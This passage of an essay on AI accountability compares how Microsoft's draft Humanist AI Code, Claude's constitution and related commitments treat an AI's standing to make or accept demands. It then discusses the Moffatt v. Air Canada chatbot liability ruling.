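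Microsoft puts more emphasis on control. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to build "humanist" systems that are subordinate to people and serve their interests. The company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control first. This settles who gives the orders, but Darwall thinks that even a private, who is also subordinate, has a standing that the sergeant must respect.

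| | Make demands | Be subject to demands | Rebuke | Accept a rebuke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Left open, like its moral status | Granted, for legitimate oversight | Left open | Left open; Claude must not undermine correction |
| Commitments on retired models | Not granted; models may express preferences | Left open | Left open; the interview could record a complaint | Left open |
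| Ending abusive conversations | Left open; Claude may leave | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Microsoft's draft code | Left open | Granted, with human control first | Left open | Left open |

### A chatbot in court

A company can't decide by itself who answers to a customer when its model gets something wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

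In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

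The decision fits the view that a company is answerable for what its system tells people, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could never owe anyone anything. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given out misleading information, not because anyone had broken a promise. Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, so he didn't need to ask what the chatbot understood.

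The ruling does count against one excuse a company might give. Löhr excused Amazon for the mistakes of the Alexa that learns, partly because of the warning in the manual. Air Canada similarly pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. A plain warning that the chatbot was often wrong might have helped the airline more than the link did.

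Before the case reached the tribunal, Moffatt had sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt could complain to a person who could at least admit that the complaint was justified, which nobody expected the chatbot to do.
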